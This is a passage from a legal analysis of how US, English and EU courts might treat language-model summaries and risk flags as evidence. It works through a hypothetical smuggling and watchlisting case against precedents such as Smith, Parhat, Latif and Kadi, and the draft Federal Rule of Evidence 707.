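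Luis's prosecutors could make the same mistake with a model. They might call an expert on smuggling who has never met the woman but has read the model's summary of her interview. If the expert tells the jury that "the file shows he charges for transport", her accusation has reached the jury and Luis can't cross-examine her. This is harder to notice than it was with the analyst's signed notes in Smith's case, because the summary combines several people's statements without quotation marks. Before the expert testifies, the judge should ask whose statements each sentence of the summary comes from.

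Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on an absent witness's testimonial report without mentioning it to the jury. Rule 703 allows experts to base opinions on inadmissible material if others in their field reasonably do so. Most courts that have considered the question read *Smith* as forbidding such reliance on testimonial reports, according to research by Liesa Richter, the committee's academic consultant. The committee expects the Supreme Court to settle the matter and has put off changing Rule 703.

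Luis probably has no right to confront the model, because courts have generally held that machine-generated data is not a witness's statement. He can insist on confronting the woman and Marta if prosecutors want the jury to believe what they said.

### How the text can escape the test for experts

After removing the hearsay, the judge must still decide whether to admit the model's conclusion. If a human expert gave it, Rule 702 would require prosecutors to show that, more likely than not, the opinion would help the jury, rested on sufficient facts, and came from reliable methods that the expert had applied reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions judges can use to assess reliability: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether specialists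 generally accept it.

Rule 702 applies to the testimony of a witness with specialised knowledge. If an expert uses a model and then testifies, the judge can examine how the expert used it. But the officer in Luis's case claims no expertise and offers no opinion. Furman's report gives the example of someone who presents a facial recognition result after having merely "pressed the button", with no idea how the system works. A party could also submit a program's output with a certificate under Rule 902(13) and call no witness. In both cases the jury receives the equivalent of an expert opinion, and it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies.

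Judges already have some ways to prevent this. Rule 701 limits ordinary witnesses to opinions based on what they perceived and forbids opinions that require specialised knowledge. The officer perceived only the printout, so Luis's lawyer can argue that reading it aloud introduces an expert opinion through a witness who couldn't give one. The judge could accept that argument, require an expert and hold a Rule 702 hearing before the trial. Another judge might treat the printout as a machine record and admit it once the officer had identified it.

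How much this matters depends on what the program did. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, gave the advisory committee the example of Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy phones. An exact copy may need no expert to support it. If police then feed the messages into an AI tool that identifies patterns or infers relationships, she thinks the result should have to pass the tests in Rule 702. Under her distinction, the line about a "pattern" in Luis's case would have to pass those tests, but the copied messages might not.

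### Draft Rule 707

In spring 2025, the advisory committee decided to seek comments on a new rule to fill this gap. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, agreed, and the draft appeared that August. Under the draft, a party offering "machine-generated" evidence without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

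The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments and heard witnesses on two days in January 2026. Of the 59 comments that arrived by the February deadline, three supported the draft rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected that "machine-generated" was too broad because it could cover emails and faxes. On 7 May the committee revised the draft but decided not to republish it before experts had examined it.

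The revised version covers the product of "artificial intelligence" that a party offers without an expert witness. It sets out Rule 702's requirements in full and makes four other main changes:

- The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
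- The party must give the other side reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond.
- The exemption for scientific instruments has gone. The rule instead exempts facts that a judge can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as distances on Google Maps.
- It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

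That definition comes from a 2020 statute and is broad enough to include many ordinary programs. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, pointed out that many common tools combine AI with other technology and that her department uses a different definition. The definition is better read as covering text from a language model, because the model writes by predicting each word and the committee's note describes AI as drawing inferences from existing data. But the definition doesn't mention text, so a prosecutor could argue that a summary is neither a prediction nor a recommendation. Adding "text" to the definition would be easier than having lawyers argue about this in every case.

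Rule 707 also applies only to evidence that would need to meet Rule 702 if a human witness gave it, a limit that matters more for summaries. A clerk would need no expertise to read a short English note and repeat its contents, so a model's plain summary of the same note might fall outside the rule. Translating *mueve gente* takes expertise, as does deciding that it is smugglers' slang or that a pattern of messages suggests a smuggling ring. The rule would therefore apply to the risk flag and to interpretations hidden in the summary. Rules 1002 and 1006 would remain the main protection against a bad paraphrase.

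### Applying the draft to Luis's file

The committee's note lists matters that a judge would usually consider. The list is already useful because a judge may consider the same matters under Rule 702.

| Matter in the committee's note | What the judge would need to know about the text on Luis |
|---|---|
| Whether the inputs and training data are good enough for this population | Whether the phone copy was complete, and how well the model handles informal Spanish among building workers |
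| Whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances | How often the model wrongly found smuggling in files that mixed tips with private messages |
| What records the system keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce the result | Whether the prompt, drafts and model version survive, and what repeated runs produce |
| Whether independent bodies have evaluated it and the defence has access | Whether a defence expert may run the same version, or the vendor's licence forbids testing |
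| Whether the other side has enough information about how and why it works | Whether Luis's lawyer received what an expert's report would contain, in time to use it |

On the facts so far, the last line of the text would probably be inadmissible. Nobody has measured how often this model reports a smuggling pattern where there is none, and the officer can't explain why it reported one here. An error rate measured on English tips would not help much, for the reasons that applied to the DNA and fingerprint tests.

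Under the note, when nobody can explain a system, the judge should also usually find that the party offering its output has not shown that the method is reliable. The party can overcome this with an expert who describes the training and produces, for example, validation studies showing a low error rate. Without that exception, the note would exclude nearly everything that a language model infers. An agency would have a real chance of getting its output admitted if it had tested its system properly, but not if it had only a vendor's assurance.

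The party could win that hearing without putting the expert in front of the jury, because the judge could hear the expert before trial and then admit the printout through the officer's testimony. The note acknowledges that jurors may find it harder to judge evidence that nobody can cross-examine, and suggests that the judge consider telling them not to assume a machine's output is reliable. Luis's lawyer could also challenge the output by showing that its results are inconsistent. If ten runs on the same file produced "organised human smuggling" four times and "informal transport of labourers" six times, the jury should hear about all ten runs.

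### Arguments over whether the rule is needed

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Owens said that federal defenders are seeing this too. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standards.

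The Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. Shapiro told the committee that AI evidence without an expert was still an anticipated problem, and that judges could handle it under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. Dozens of critical comments called the first draft overbroad, premature or likely to cause too much litigation, according to Lexvisio (2026), a website that follows the rulemaking. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the business-oriented group Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), proposed that the October experts first consider whether either AI rule is necessary.

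There is little evidence about how often AI output is used without an expert. Defenders may see this mainly in cases that end in guilty pleas, which leave no written opinion. Prosecutors and defenders have opposite interests in the outcome, so neither side's impression can replace a count. The committee could ask the Federal Judicial Center, which surveyed judges about deepfakes, to survey them about this too.

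The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supports the rule's aim but argues that its published text would encourage unreliable evidence. Several commenters similarly said that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert might seem to permit leaving the expert out. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who helped the committee with the draft, replied in a comment letter that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right that the present rules don't bar AI evidence without an expert. The revised version also weakens the objection by making an expert the norm, although lawyers would certainly try to stretch the exception for "exceptional circumstances".

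Some commenters want to require an expert every time, and the committee considered two versions of that requirement. One required an expert to persuade the judge, and the other also required an expert at trial, where the defence could cross-examine them. Opponents replied that good independent tests might show a system is reliable without an expert, and that a strict requirement could become outdated. Members preferred a compromise with exceptions.

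For a flag against a defendant, the strictest version seems better. An expert can't explain why the model chose a particular word, but the defense can make them admit that nobody tested the model on Spanish messages. A jury instruction can't draw out that admission. The cost would fall mainly on the prosecution, which has more money than most defendants and chose to use the tool. But a defendant who wanted to use an AI analysis of his own messages would also need an expert, and might not be able to afford one.

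Another objection is that Rule 702 was written for people. A January hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) includes an argument for separate standards for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt language written for human experts. The committee answered that a model's conclusion would then face one test when an expert presented it and another when no expert did. The committee's note partly meets the objection by listing matters that apply only to machines, such as training data and deleted logs.

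### What happened after May

The committee scheduled a meeting with technical experts and trial lawyers for 15 October 2026 in Boston to discuss Rule 707 and the draft on deepfakes. It is unclear whether that meeting produced a formal decision on Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on lawyers, how quickly the technology is changing and the difficulty of defining AI. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

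Even a quick revival of the proposed rule would come too late to help Luis. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. A draft published for comment in summer 2027 probably could not take effect before December 2029. Judges will therefore decide these cases one at a time for years, as some prefer. Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no standing orders on AI, according to a legal update on Mondaq.

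### New York, Ontario and England

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust, a New York court set its own requirements for AI-generated evidence. An expert witness had used Microsoft Copilot to check his damages calculation but couldn't recall his prompt or explain how Copilot worked. Judge Jonathan Schopf put a simple investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers, between about $948,000 and $951,000. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that the court should then hold a hearing on whether it is admissible. Other New York judges don't have to follow the ruling, but any judge can repeat his experiment with an AI-generated summary.

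*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario is drafting civil court rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text in November 2026.

Courts in England and Wales start from the opposite assumption to Rule 707, presuming that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that it was. Parliament repealed that section because the proof was burdensome and most computer errors were thought to be obvious or the result of bad data.

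The Post Office scandal showed how the presumption can harm a defendant. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, showed shortfalls at branches where no money was missing, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in them. A sub-postmaster who said the computer was wrong had to find evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, held the error logs. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs could have caused the shortfalls, and Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began reviewing how criminal courts treat evidence from software, including whether to change the presumption.

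Even if the presumption survives the review, it should carry little weight for language models. It concerns whether a machine was working properly, and a model that writes "smuggling" where the source has *mueve gente* is working as designed. An English judge could therefore accept that the program ran normally without learning whether the sentence is right.

Another English rule gives Luis more protection. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a statement produced by a machine depends on information that a person supplied, prosecutors can't use it to prove a fact unless they prove that the information was accurate. A summary of a tip depends entirely on what the tipster reported, so the prosecution would have to prove that the woman's report was true, and it would then have little need for the summary.

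*UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that an English judge told expert witnesses in November to be transparent about their use of AI, as the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts, had recommended. That instruction wouldn't apply to an officer who presents a printout without claiming expertise.

### Decisions outside the trial

The US rules described here govern trials, but Rule 1101 exempts grand juries, applications for arrest and search warrants, bail hearings and sentencing from most of them. A prosecutor who can't show the model's text to a trial jury could still show it to the grand jury that decides whether to charge Luis. A sentencing judge could also read it, though due process requires that information used at sentencing be reasonably reliable.

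Immigration judges are not bound by the Federal Rules of Evidence either. They ask whether a document is probative and whether its use is fair, and they regularly accept hearsay. Officials can nominate someone to the terrorist watchlist or refuse a visa without a trial. If a federal judge excluded the entire text and the jury acquitted Luis, an immigration officer could still read in the same file that he was part of an organised smuggling operation.

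## Decide whether it supports a watchlisting or other security measure

An officer who wants to put Luis on the terrorist watchlist never has to persuade a jury, so the rules that protect him at trial don't help him here. Suppose an agent interviews another tenant above the bakery and types up this note:

> Tenant says Luis sends his brother Andrés about $200 a month. Andrés drives a bus back home. Police there questioned him in 2018 about a gang that extorts bus drivers, then let him go.

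In 2025 the US government designated several Latin American gangs as terrorist organisations. Suppose this gang is one of them, and a model condenses the note for a watchlist nomination as "Luis makes monthly payments to his brother, a member of a designated terrorist organisation." The note mentions the payments but contains no statement that Andrés belongs to the gang. The police may well have questioned him as a victim.

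### What the government has to show

Placing someone on the watchlist requires reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in terrorism, which includes aiding it. According to *Maniar v. Noem* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), which draws on the FBI's account of the process, the suspicion must rest on credible investigative information. With the model's sentence in the file, an officer could argue that Luis aids terrorism by paying a member of the gang. The agent's note describes a man who supports his brother, but contains no specific fact that would justify suspecting him.

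To put Luis on the No Fly List as well, the government would have to find that he poses a threat of one of four things:

- committing terrorism with respect to an aircraft
- committing domestic terrorism with respect to the US homeland
- committing international terrorism against a US government facility abroad
- engaging in or conducting a violent act of terrorism that he is operationally capable of carrying out

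All four criteria concern violence that Luis himself might commit. Sending money to his brother doesn't show that he meets any of them, even if Andrés runs the gang. A reviewer should therefore write down which criterion each sentence of an assessment is meant to support, because an assessment can be accurate and still not show that a person meets the criteria. Nobody outside the government can do this for the Selectee List, since GAO left the list's additional criteria out of its 2025 watchlist report as too sensitive to publish.

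A US citizen who remains on the No Fly List after the government's redress procedure can petition a federal court of appeals. The judges accept the agency's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them, which is a less demanding test than it sounds. It requires only relevant evidence that a reasonable person might accept as proof of a conclusion. The judges therefore decide whether a reasonable official could have suspected Luis on this file, not whether they suspect him themselves. No later stage applies a stricter test that might expose a false sentence in the file.

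### An order that followed another agency's recommendation

Saad bin Khalid's challenge to his place on the No Fly List shows how this review works. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the redress procedure, gave him two unclassified reasons for the listing. The government was concerned about his association with a known terrorist organisation and about his candour in an FBI interview in 2012, when he was 16 or 17. Khalid answered that he had no such association and had told the truth as far as he remembered it. He later argued that the listing probably relied on unreliable statements by his estranged mother.

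In *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026), the D.C. Circuit read the whole record, including the secret part, and upheld TSA's order. The TSA Administrator's findings and analysis "closely tracked" a recommendation from the Threat Screening Center, which manages the watchlist. The judges accepted this because an agency can be expected to respect the views of a more competent one, and the Center runs the central store of intelligence on watchlisted people. They had no jurisdiction over the Center in this kind of case, so they could review only the record before TSA. They described their role in checking facts about national security as "highly deferential".

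The opinion does not mention language models. But suppose a model had drafted the Center's recommendation on Luis, including the sentence about Andrés. The Administrator would repeat the sentence in the order, and the judges would find the order consistent with the recommendation. Officials would have approved the sentence in the nomination, the recommendation and the order, although perhaps nobody had compared it with the agent's note.

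The court would also have less reason to accept the recommendation. The Center deserves respect because its staff know how to judge intelligence, and the recommendation reflects that skill if an analyst there compared the draft with the underlying reports. If the analyst approved the draft in a few seconds, the Administrator has deferred to a language model, and the court has accepted that deference.

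The judges can catch some errors by applying a rule they cited, that an agency's decision cannot stand if the agency's own record "flatly" contradicts the decision's factual premise. This rule would help Luis only if the agent's note was in TSA's record. It might not help even then, because the note never addresses whether Andrés is a member and so doesn't contradict the claim that he is. Luis's lawyer would do better to argue that the claim lacks substantial evidence, since a reasonable person who read the note would not accept it as proof of membership.

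Luis's lawyer may never see the secret part of the record, so the judge has to ask the government whether a model drafted any part of the recommendation and, if so, whether the record includes the source documents for that part. If those documents are missing, the judge can send the order back to TSA for a fuller explanation.

### When the court refused to trust unsourced reports

Two Guantánamo cases from the same court give conflicting guidance on how far judges should trust an intelligence document. One concerned Huzaifa Parhat, a member of the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. He fled China in 2001 and lived in a Uighur camp in Afghanistan. A panel of three US officers classified him as an enemy combatant, although it accepted that he had never fought the United States or its allies. It reasoned that the camp belonged to a Uighur group that had links to al-Qaida and the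 Taliban and was fighting the United States or its allies.

In the D.C. Circuit case *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), the main evidence for the group's links and hostilities came from four US intelligence documents. They described events that had "reportedly" happened or that someone "suspected", almost always without identifying who had reported or suspected them. Judge Merrick Garland wrote for a unanimous court that neither the officers nor the judges could assess whether these claims were reliable. The government therefore had to release Parhat, transfer him or hold a new hearing.

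The government had argued that several claims were reliable because they appeared in at least three documents. Garland replied by quoting Lewis Carroll's Bellman, who insists that whatever he says three times is true. Many of the claims used identical wording, so the later documents might have copied the earlier ones. Parhat had offered substantial support for his argument that the original source was the Chinese government, which was not neutral about Uighurs. Garland added that some detainees might have been speculating, and that report writers could have made the speculation look certain by repeating it.

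A language model makes this kind of copying harder to detect. Garland could suspect a common source because the sentences matched, but a model that drafts three documents from one report will usually word the claim differently each time, so the documents will look like independent accounts. A reviewer therefore has to trace each document to its source, as with several risk flags from one tip.

The government also argued that the State and Defense Departments would not have put unreliable statements in intelligence documents. Garland thought this argument came close to treating whatever the government says as true. The repeated "reportedly" suggested to him that the departments had doubts of their own. A model summarising a document may also drop "reportedly", which makes the claim sound certain. The nomination's sentence about Andrés has no such qualifier.

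Garland accepted that the government might withhold an original source to protect an informant's identity and show in some other way that the information was reliable. *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0* (2016), a Brookings study of the Guantánamo cases, notes that judges who later heard detainees' habeas corpus petitions, which challenge the legality of detention, appear to have read *Parhat* as requiring close attention to reliability.

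The watchlist standard requires only reasonable suspicion, but it also calls for "credible" information. The government could try to distinguish *Parhat* because the officers in that case had to find that Parhat was more likely than not an enemy combatant. The lower watchlist threshold reduces how much evidence an agency needs, but it doesn't help a judge decide whether a claim is credible when nobody can tell where it came from.

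### When the court presumed a report was accurate

Three years later the same court trusted an intelligence report far more. Pakistani forces had seized Adnan Latif, a Yemeni, near the Afghan border in late 2001. According to a US report of an interview with him, a man called Ibrahim had recruited him for jihad, and the Taliban had trained him and sent him to the front. Latif said the interviewers had misunderstood him or attributed someone else's words to him. He said he had travelled to get treatment for a head injury from a 1994 car accident, and that Ibrahim was a charity worker who had promised to help.

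A trial judge ordered Latif's release in 2010. The judge doubted that the report accurately recorded Latif's words, found nothing to corroborate its incriminating parts and considered Latif's own story plausible. In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), the D.C. Circuit set that decision aside by two votes to one. It held that courts hearing Guantánamo detainees' habeas cases must apply a presumption of regularity to official records, including intelligence reports, which means presuming that officials did their jobs properly unless there is good evidence that they did not.

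Judge Janice Rogers Brown explained that this presumption covers only the work of the official who writes an intelligence report. A court must presume that the official identified the source correctly and summarised the source's statement accurately, but not that the source told the truth. On this view, the court hearing Luis's case would presume that the tenant called Andrés a gang member, but could still conclude that the tenant was wrong.

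In practice, the limited presumption can settle a case. Everyone agreed that if Latif had said what the report attributed to him, his detention was lawful. The presumption could also settle Luis's case, because reasonable suspicion requires so little. If a court accepts that a neighbour identified Andrés as a member, an officer may need nothing more to justify the nomination.

Brookings distinguishes a presumption of authenticity from a presumption of accuracy, though lawyers often argue about both at once. A court that presumes authenticity accepts that a document is what it appears to be, such as a real interview summary from the stated date. Most of the Guantánamo trial judges had been willing to presume authenticity but had refused to presume accuracy. Presuming that the nomination about Luis is authentic does him little harm, because the dispute is over whether it accurately reports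 the tenant's words.

### Whether a model's summary earns the presumption

Judge David Tatel, dissenting in *Latif*, argued that courts presume a tax receipt or a court's minutes to be accurate because they come from reliable processes, which are usually open to inspection or familiar to judges. The report on Latif came out of what he called "the fog of war", through interpreters and a secret method that the judges knew little about. He would have let judges give such a report some weight, but only after they had examined it.

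Tatel listed errors that had already come to light in similar files. Because of a typing mistake, the government insisted for more than three years that one detainee had manned an anti-aircraft weapon. In another man's case, three reports had wrong dates because someone had confused the Western and Islamic calendars. Latif's report recorded a hand injury, while his medical records described a head injury. It also listed him as unmarried, although he said he had a wife and son. Tatel compared the process to the game of telephone. The imam Abdul Fadel could have become Abu Fazl, a Taliban commander, as the words passed from Latif to an interpreter, a note-taker and a report writer.

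Brown thought this very unlikely. The report described recruitment, weapons training and service at the front under a named commander. In her view, a good-faith mistake could hardly have produced so much incriminating detail, and without evidence she would not assume that anyone had invented it. She treated the wrong injury as a clerical error. A commentary on Lawfare, a website on national-security law, leaned towards Tatel, though its writer admitted that this might be because the government had blacked out less of Tatel's opinion.

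Brown's reasoning is persuasive for errors made by people, who tend to mishear single words and leave gaps or contradictions. It doesn't work for a language model, which can add incriminating detail that fits the rest of the story without anyone acting in bad faith. If police questioned a man about a gang, for example, a model may add that he belongs to it, and the claim will fit the rest of the paragraph. A court therefore can't treat a summary's detail and consistency as a sign that the source said what the summary reports.

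A government lawyer could accept Tatel's reasoning and still argue that a judge might know more about a model than any judge knew about Latif's interrogators. The interpreters and note-takers of 2001 left almost no record of how well they worked, while an agency can test a model on hundreds of files, save every draft and publish the error rate. The lawyer could add that Brown based the presumption on respect between branches of government, so a court need not understand how an agency writes its reports. An official would still sign the nomination, and the presumption would apply to that official.

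The argument about testing is good, but it helps only an agency that has done the tests and kept the records. An agency that has done neither is in much the same position as the one in *Latif*, except that the author of its summary is a language model and can't testify. The argument about the signature is weaker. A court can presume that the official followed the agency's procedure, which supports the summary's accuracy if the procedure required comparing it with the source. But if the procedure required only a click on "approve", the official could have followed it without reading the summary.

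The practical reason for presuming a report accurate is also weaker when a model wrote it. The order that governed the Guantánamo cases let trial judges presume accuracy if the government showed that this was necessary to avoid an "undue burden". Finding an interrogator's notes years after a war can be a burden, and the government did not produce the notes from Latif's interrogation at trial. It later claimed to have found them and said they confirmed the report. But an agency that gives a model a note already has the note in its system and can attach it to the nomination.

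The Supreme Court declined to hear Latif's case in June 2012, and it remains the best authority for a government lawyer who wants a court to presume that a model's summary is accurate. Luis's lawyer should answer that the court in Latif presumed that an official had summarised a statement accurately, and should ask which official, if any, summarised this one.

### Flags with no stated basis

A nomination might contain only a flag, such as "Luis: elevated risk of terrorist association", with no reasons. US courts have long dealt with a similar problem in anonymous tips. Their decisions concern brief police stops, so they don't bind the agencies that run the watchlist, but like the watchlist they use a reasonable suspicion test.

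In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found someone who matched the description, saw nothing else suspicious, searched him and found a gun. The Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful. The caller had correctly described the young man's appearance and location, which any passer-by could have done, but police had no reason to think the caller knew about a hidden gun.

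The same mistake is easy to make with a flag. An officer might check that Luis lives above the bakery, owns a white van and sends money abroad, then conclude that the flag is reliable because all the details were correct. None of these facts suggests terrorism, so confirming them shows only that the officer has found the right person.

*Navarette v. California* (2014) reached the opposite result, by five votes to four. A 911 caller reported that a pickup truck had just run her off the road, and gave its model and number plate. Police found the truck, followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving and then stopped it. The majority thought the tip reliable enough because the caller had witnessed the danger herself, reported it promptly and used a system that lets police record and trace calls. It also thought the driving she described gave police reason to suspect that the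 driver was drunk.

A bare flag usually has none of these strengths. The model did not witness anything, and the flag may rest on a note that is years old. A provenance record would at least let an officer trace the flag to the documents behind it. If those documents include a first-hand account of a crime, given soon after it happened, the officer should rely on that account and cite it in the nomination. If they include only the tenant's remarks about Andrés, the flag adds no fact that could justify suspicion.

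The best precedent for an agency with a well-tested system is *Florida v. Harris* (2013), in which police searched a truck after a drug-detection dog's alert. A dog can't explain its alert, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that good results in controlled tests can be enough for a court to trust the alert, unless the defendant produces evidence against it. The defendant can challenge the quality of the tests or the handler's behavior.

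This decision supports giving weight to a flag from a system that has proved accurate in good tests, but only if the tests resemble the real task. A drug dog's trainer knows which car contains the drugs, but agencies seldom find out which of the people they flagged were terrorists. A dog's alert also leads to a search that soon shows whether it was right, whereas a flag that nobody checks can keep someone on a watchlist for years. When many people are screened and few are threats, most flags can be wrong even if the error rate is low.

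### The British approach

British courts also defer on national security, but they hear more evidence. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), the government wanted to deport a Pakistani imam whom it linked to an Islamist armed group. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the government need not prove to the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, that someone is a danger, because that judgment is a prediction. Lord Slynn added that if the government relies on specific past acts, it should prove them to that standard. Casemine, a case-law website, summarises the decision more broadly, as holding that the facts need no such proof, so an advocate should quote Lord Slynn instead.

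In *Begum* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of Shamima Begum, who left London for Syria at 15 and later lost her British citizenship. It held that the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) may not replace the Home Secretary's assessment of the danger with its own. SIAC can intervene if, for example, the decision was irrational or rested on a finding that no evidence supports. The second ground matters most for a model's summary, because the claim that Andrés is a gang member is such a finding.

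The Supreme Court returned to the question in *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). U3, a British and Moroccan woman, had lived with her husband and children in territory held by the Islamic State group in Syria. The Home Secretary took away her citizenship in 2017 because officials assessed that she was aligned with the group. SIAC examined the evidence in detail and found that her husband had subjected her to serious violence and coercive control. After also considering her social media posts and some closed evidence, it concluded that the Home Secretary could rationally regard her as a danger, and that it did not matter whether SIAC agreed.

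U3 argued that SIAC should make its own findings on the "building blocks" of the assessment, such as whether she had aligned with the group, and that the Home Secretary should have to decide again if those findings allowed a different view of the danger. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed her appeal and held that SIAC had approached the case properly, as Khan reports in *Supreme Court*.

Luis would still have two advantages before SIAC that he would lack in the D.C. Circuit. SIAC can hear evidence that the Home Secretary never saw, so he could submit a letter from the foreign police confirming that Andrés was a victim. Officials must also keep the assessment under review during the appeal and tell the Home Secretary about anything that undermines it. The updated assessment then replaces the original. His special advocate should ask for both versions, because an update could remove the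 model's sentence but keep the conclusion that depended on it.

If SIAC found that nothing supported the claim about Andrés, it could uphold the decision only if the government showed that the decision would inevitably have been the same without the error. That would be hard to show if the remaining evidence was $200 a month and a police interview.

### What the EU's highest court demands

The EU Court of Justice checks the facts more strictly. After the September 2001 attacks, a United Nations committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets. The court struck down the first freeze in 2008 because he had not had a chance to answer the case against him. The EU then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, heard his comments and listed him again.

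In *Commission v Kadi* (2013, "*Kadi II*"), the court held that a decision to list someone needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". Judges must check whether the evidence substantiates the reasons in the summary, not just whether the reasons sound plausible. The burden of proof is on the authority. It need not produce everything it holds, but the judges must decide on the basis of what it does produce. The court found one reason, that Kadi owned firms in Albania with links to extremists, too vague because it did not identify the firms or give dates. The other reasons were specific enough, but the EU had produced no evidence to support them against his detailed denials.

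This approach suits machine-written summaries because the judges in Kadi also had a fluent text without supporting evidence. The EU authorities had relied on another body's summary without seeing its evidence, much as TSA would if it relied on a model's summary in the Center's recommendation. The court did allow one substantiated reason to support a listing if that reason was sufficient by itself. If Luis's file also contained a recorded call in which he offered the gang money, the false sentence about his brother would not prevent his listing.

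### Three possible rules

Courts have not settled whether their deference extends to text that a model wrote. They could apply one of three rules:

- Under full deference, they would presume that the summary is accurate unless Luis produces clear evidence against it.
- Under deference with a provenance record, they would presume accuracy only if the agency produces the record of how it made the summary. Without the record, they would treat the summary as ordinary hearsay and weigh it with everything else.
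- Under a source-only rule, they would ignore any statement whose source document the judge can't read.

The table applies each rule to the sentence about Andrés.

| What the agency gives the judge | Full deference | Deference with a provenance record | Source-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's note and the full record | The sentence fails if the judge compares it with the note | The sentence fails if the judge compares it with the note | The sentence fails if the judge compares it with the note |
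| Only the summary, although the note survives | The sentence stands | The sentence counts for little unless the agency produces the note | The sentence counts for nothing unless the agency produces the note |
| The summary and sworn evidence from an officer who read the note before someone destroyed it | The sentence stands | The judge questions the officer and gives the sentence whatever weight the answers deserve | The sentence counts for nothing |

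Full deference doesn't work when the agency withholds the note, because Luis needs clear evidence that the tenant never called Andrés a member, and the best evidence is in the agency's files. Garland warned in *Parhat* that a presumption can't really be rebutted if nobody can examine its basis. Full deference could also let an agency improve its chances in court by attaching less supporting material to its nominations.

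The source-only rule protects Luis best but is sometimes too strict. Suppose a foreign police force had sent the agency a reliable report that named Andrés as a member, on condition that nobody outside the agency saw it. The sentence would be true, but the judge would have to ignore it. The rule would also exclude many summaries written by people, such as reports from allied agencies that never share their sources. Under *Parhat*, the government can support a report in other ways.

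Deference with a provenance record seems the best rule. An agency that can show how it produced an assessment keeps the presumption, and one that can't may still offer a witness who read the source. The rule also gives agencies a reason to save drafts and notes. Its weakness, as the table's first row shows, is that a complete record doesn't help if nobody reads it. A judge with a 2,000-page file may not reach the tenant's note. The judge can order the agency to file the nomination with the supporting passage beside each sentence, which would show that no passage supports "a member of a designated terrorist organisation".

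Even with a complete record, the judge should defer only on matters that need an intelligence officer's expertise. An experienced analyst may know more than a judge about whether regular payments to a gang member suggest that someone is dangerous. But a judge does not need that expertise to read a short note and see whether the tenant called Andrés a member.

Full deference is easiest to defend in an emergency. If Luis is about to board a plane tonight and the summary describes a bomb, an officer should stop him first and look for the note afterwards. But a watchlist entry can last for years, so the agency has time to check the note. Keeping him on a lesser list in the meantime, with extra screening at airports, can also do serious harm. In *Maniar*, the government told Ashraf Maniar in August 2020 that it had taken him off the No Fly List. He alleges that less than two weeks later, officials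 in Pakistan put a bag over his head, questioned him for three days, and told him that the United States had shared information linking him to terrorism. The judge dismissed his case in April 2026 without testing that account. A foreign officer who had only the model's sentence about Luis could not check it against the note.

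## Give the person a case they can answer

Luis could check the claim, because he knows that Andrés drives a bus and can ask his brother what the police wanted in 2018. If the gang had been demanding money from Andrés, a copy of his complaint might settle the matter in a day. No analyst or judge starts with that knowledge. The person an assessment describes is often the only one who can tell that it has merged two people or got a date wrong, so showing them the claim is fair and also tests its accuracy.

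An error can last for years when the person it affects never sees it. In 2004 the government put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian student at Stanford University, on the No Fly List because of an official's mistake. Brown (2014) recounts in *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* that the government removed her soon afterwards and had found by February 2006 that she had "no nexus to terrorism". It did not discover the mistake until 2013. By then it had revoked her student visa and refused her another, in a letter on which someone had handwritten "Terrorist". A court that read classified material left the refusal in place, so the mistake may not explain everything that happened to her.

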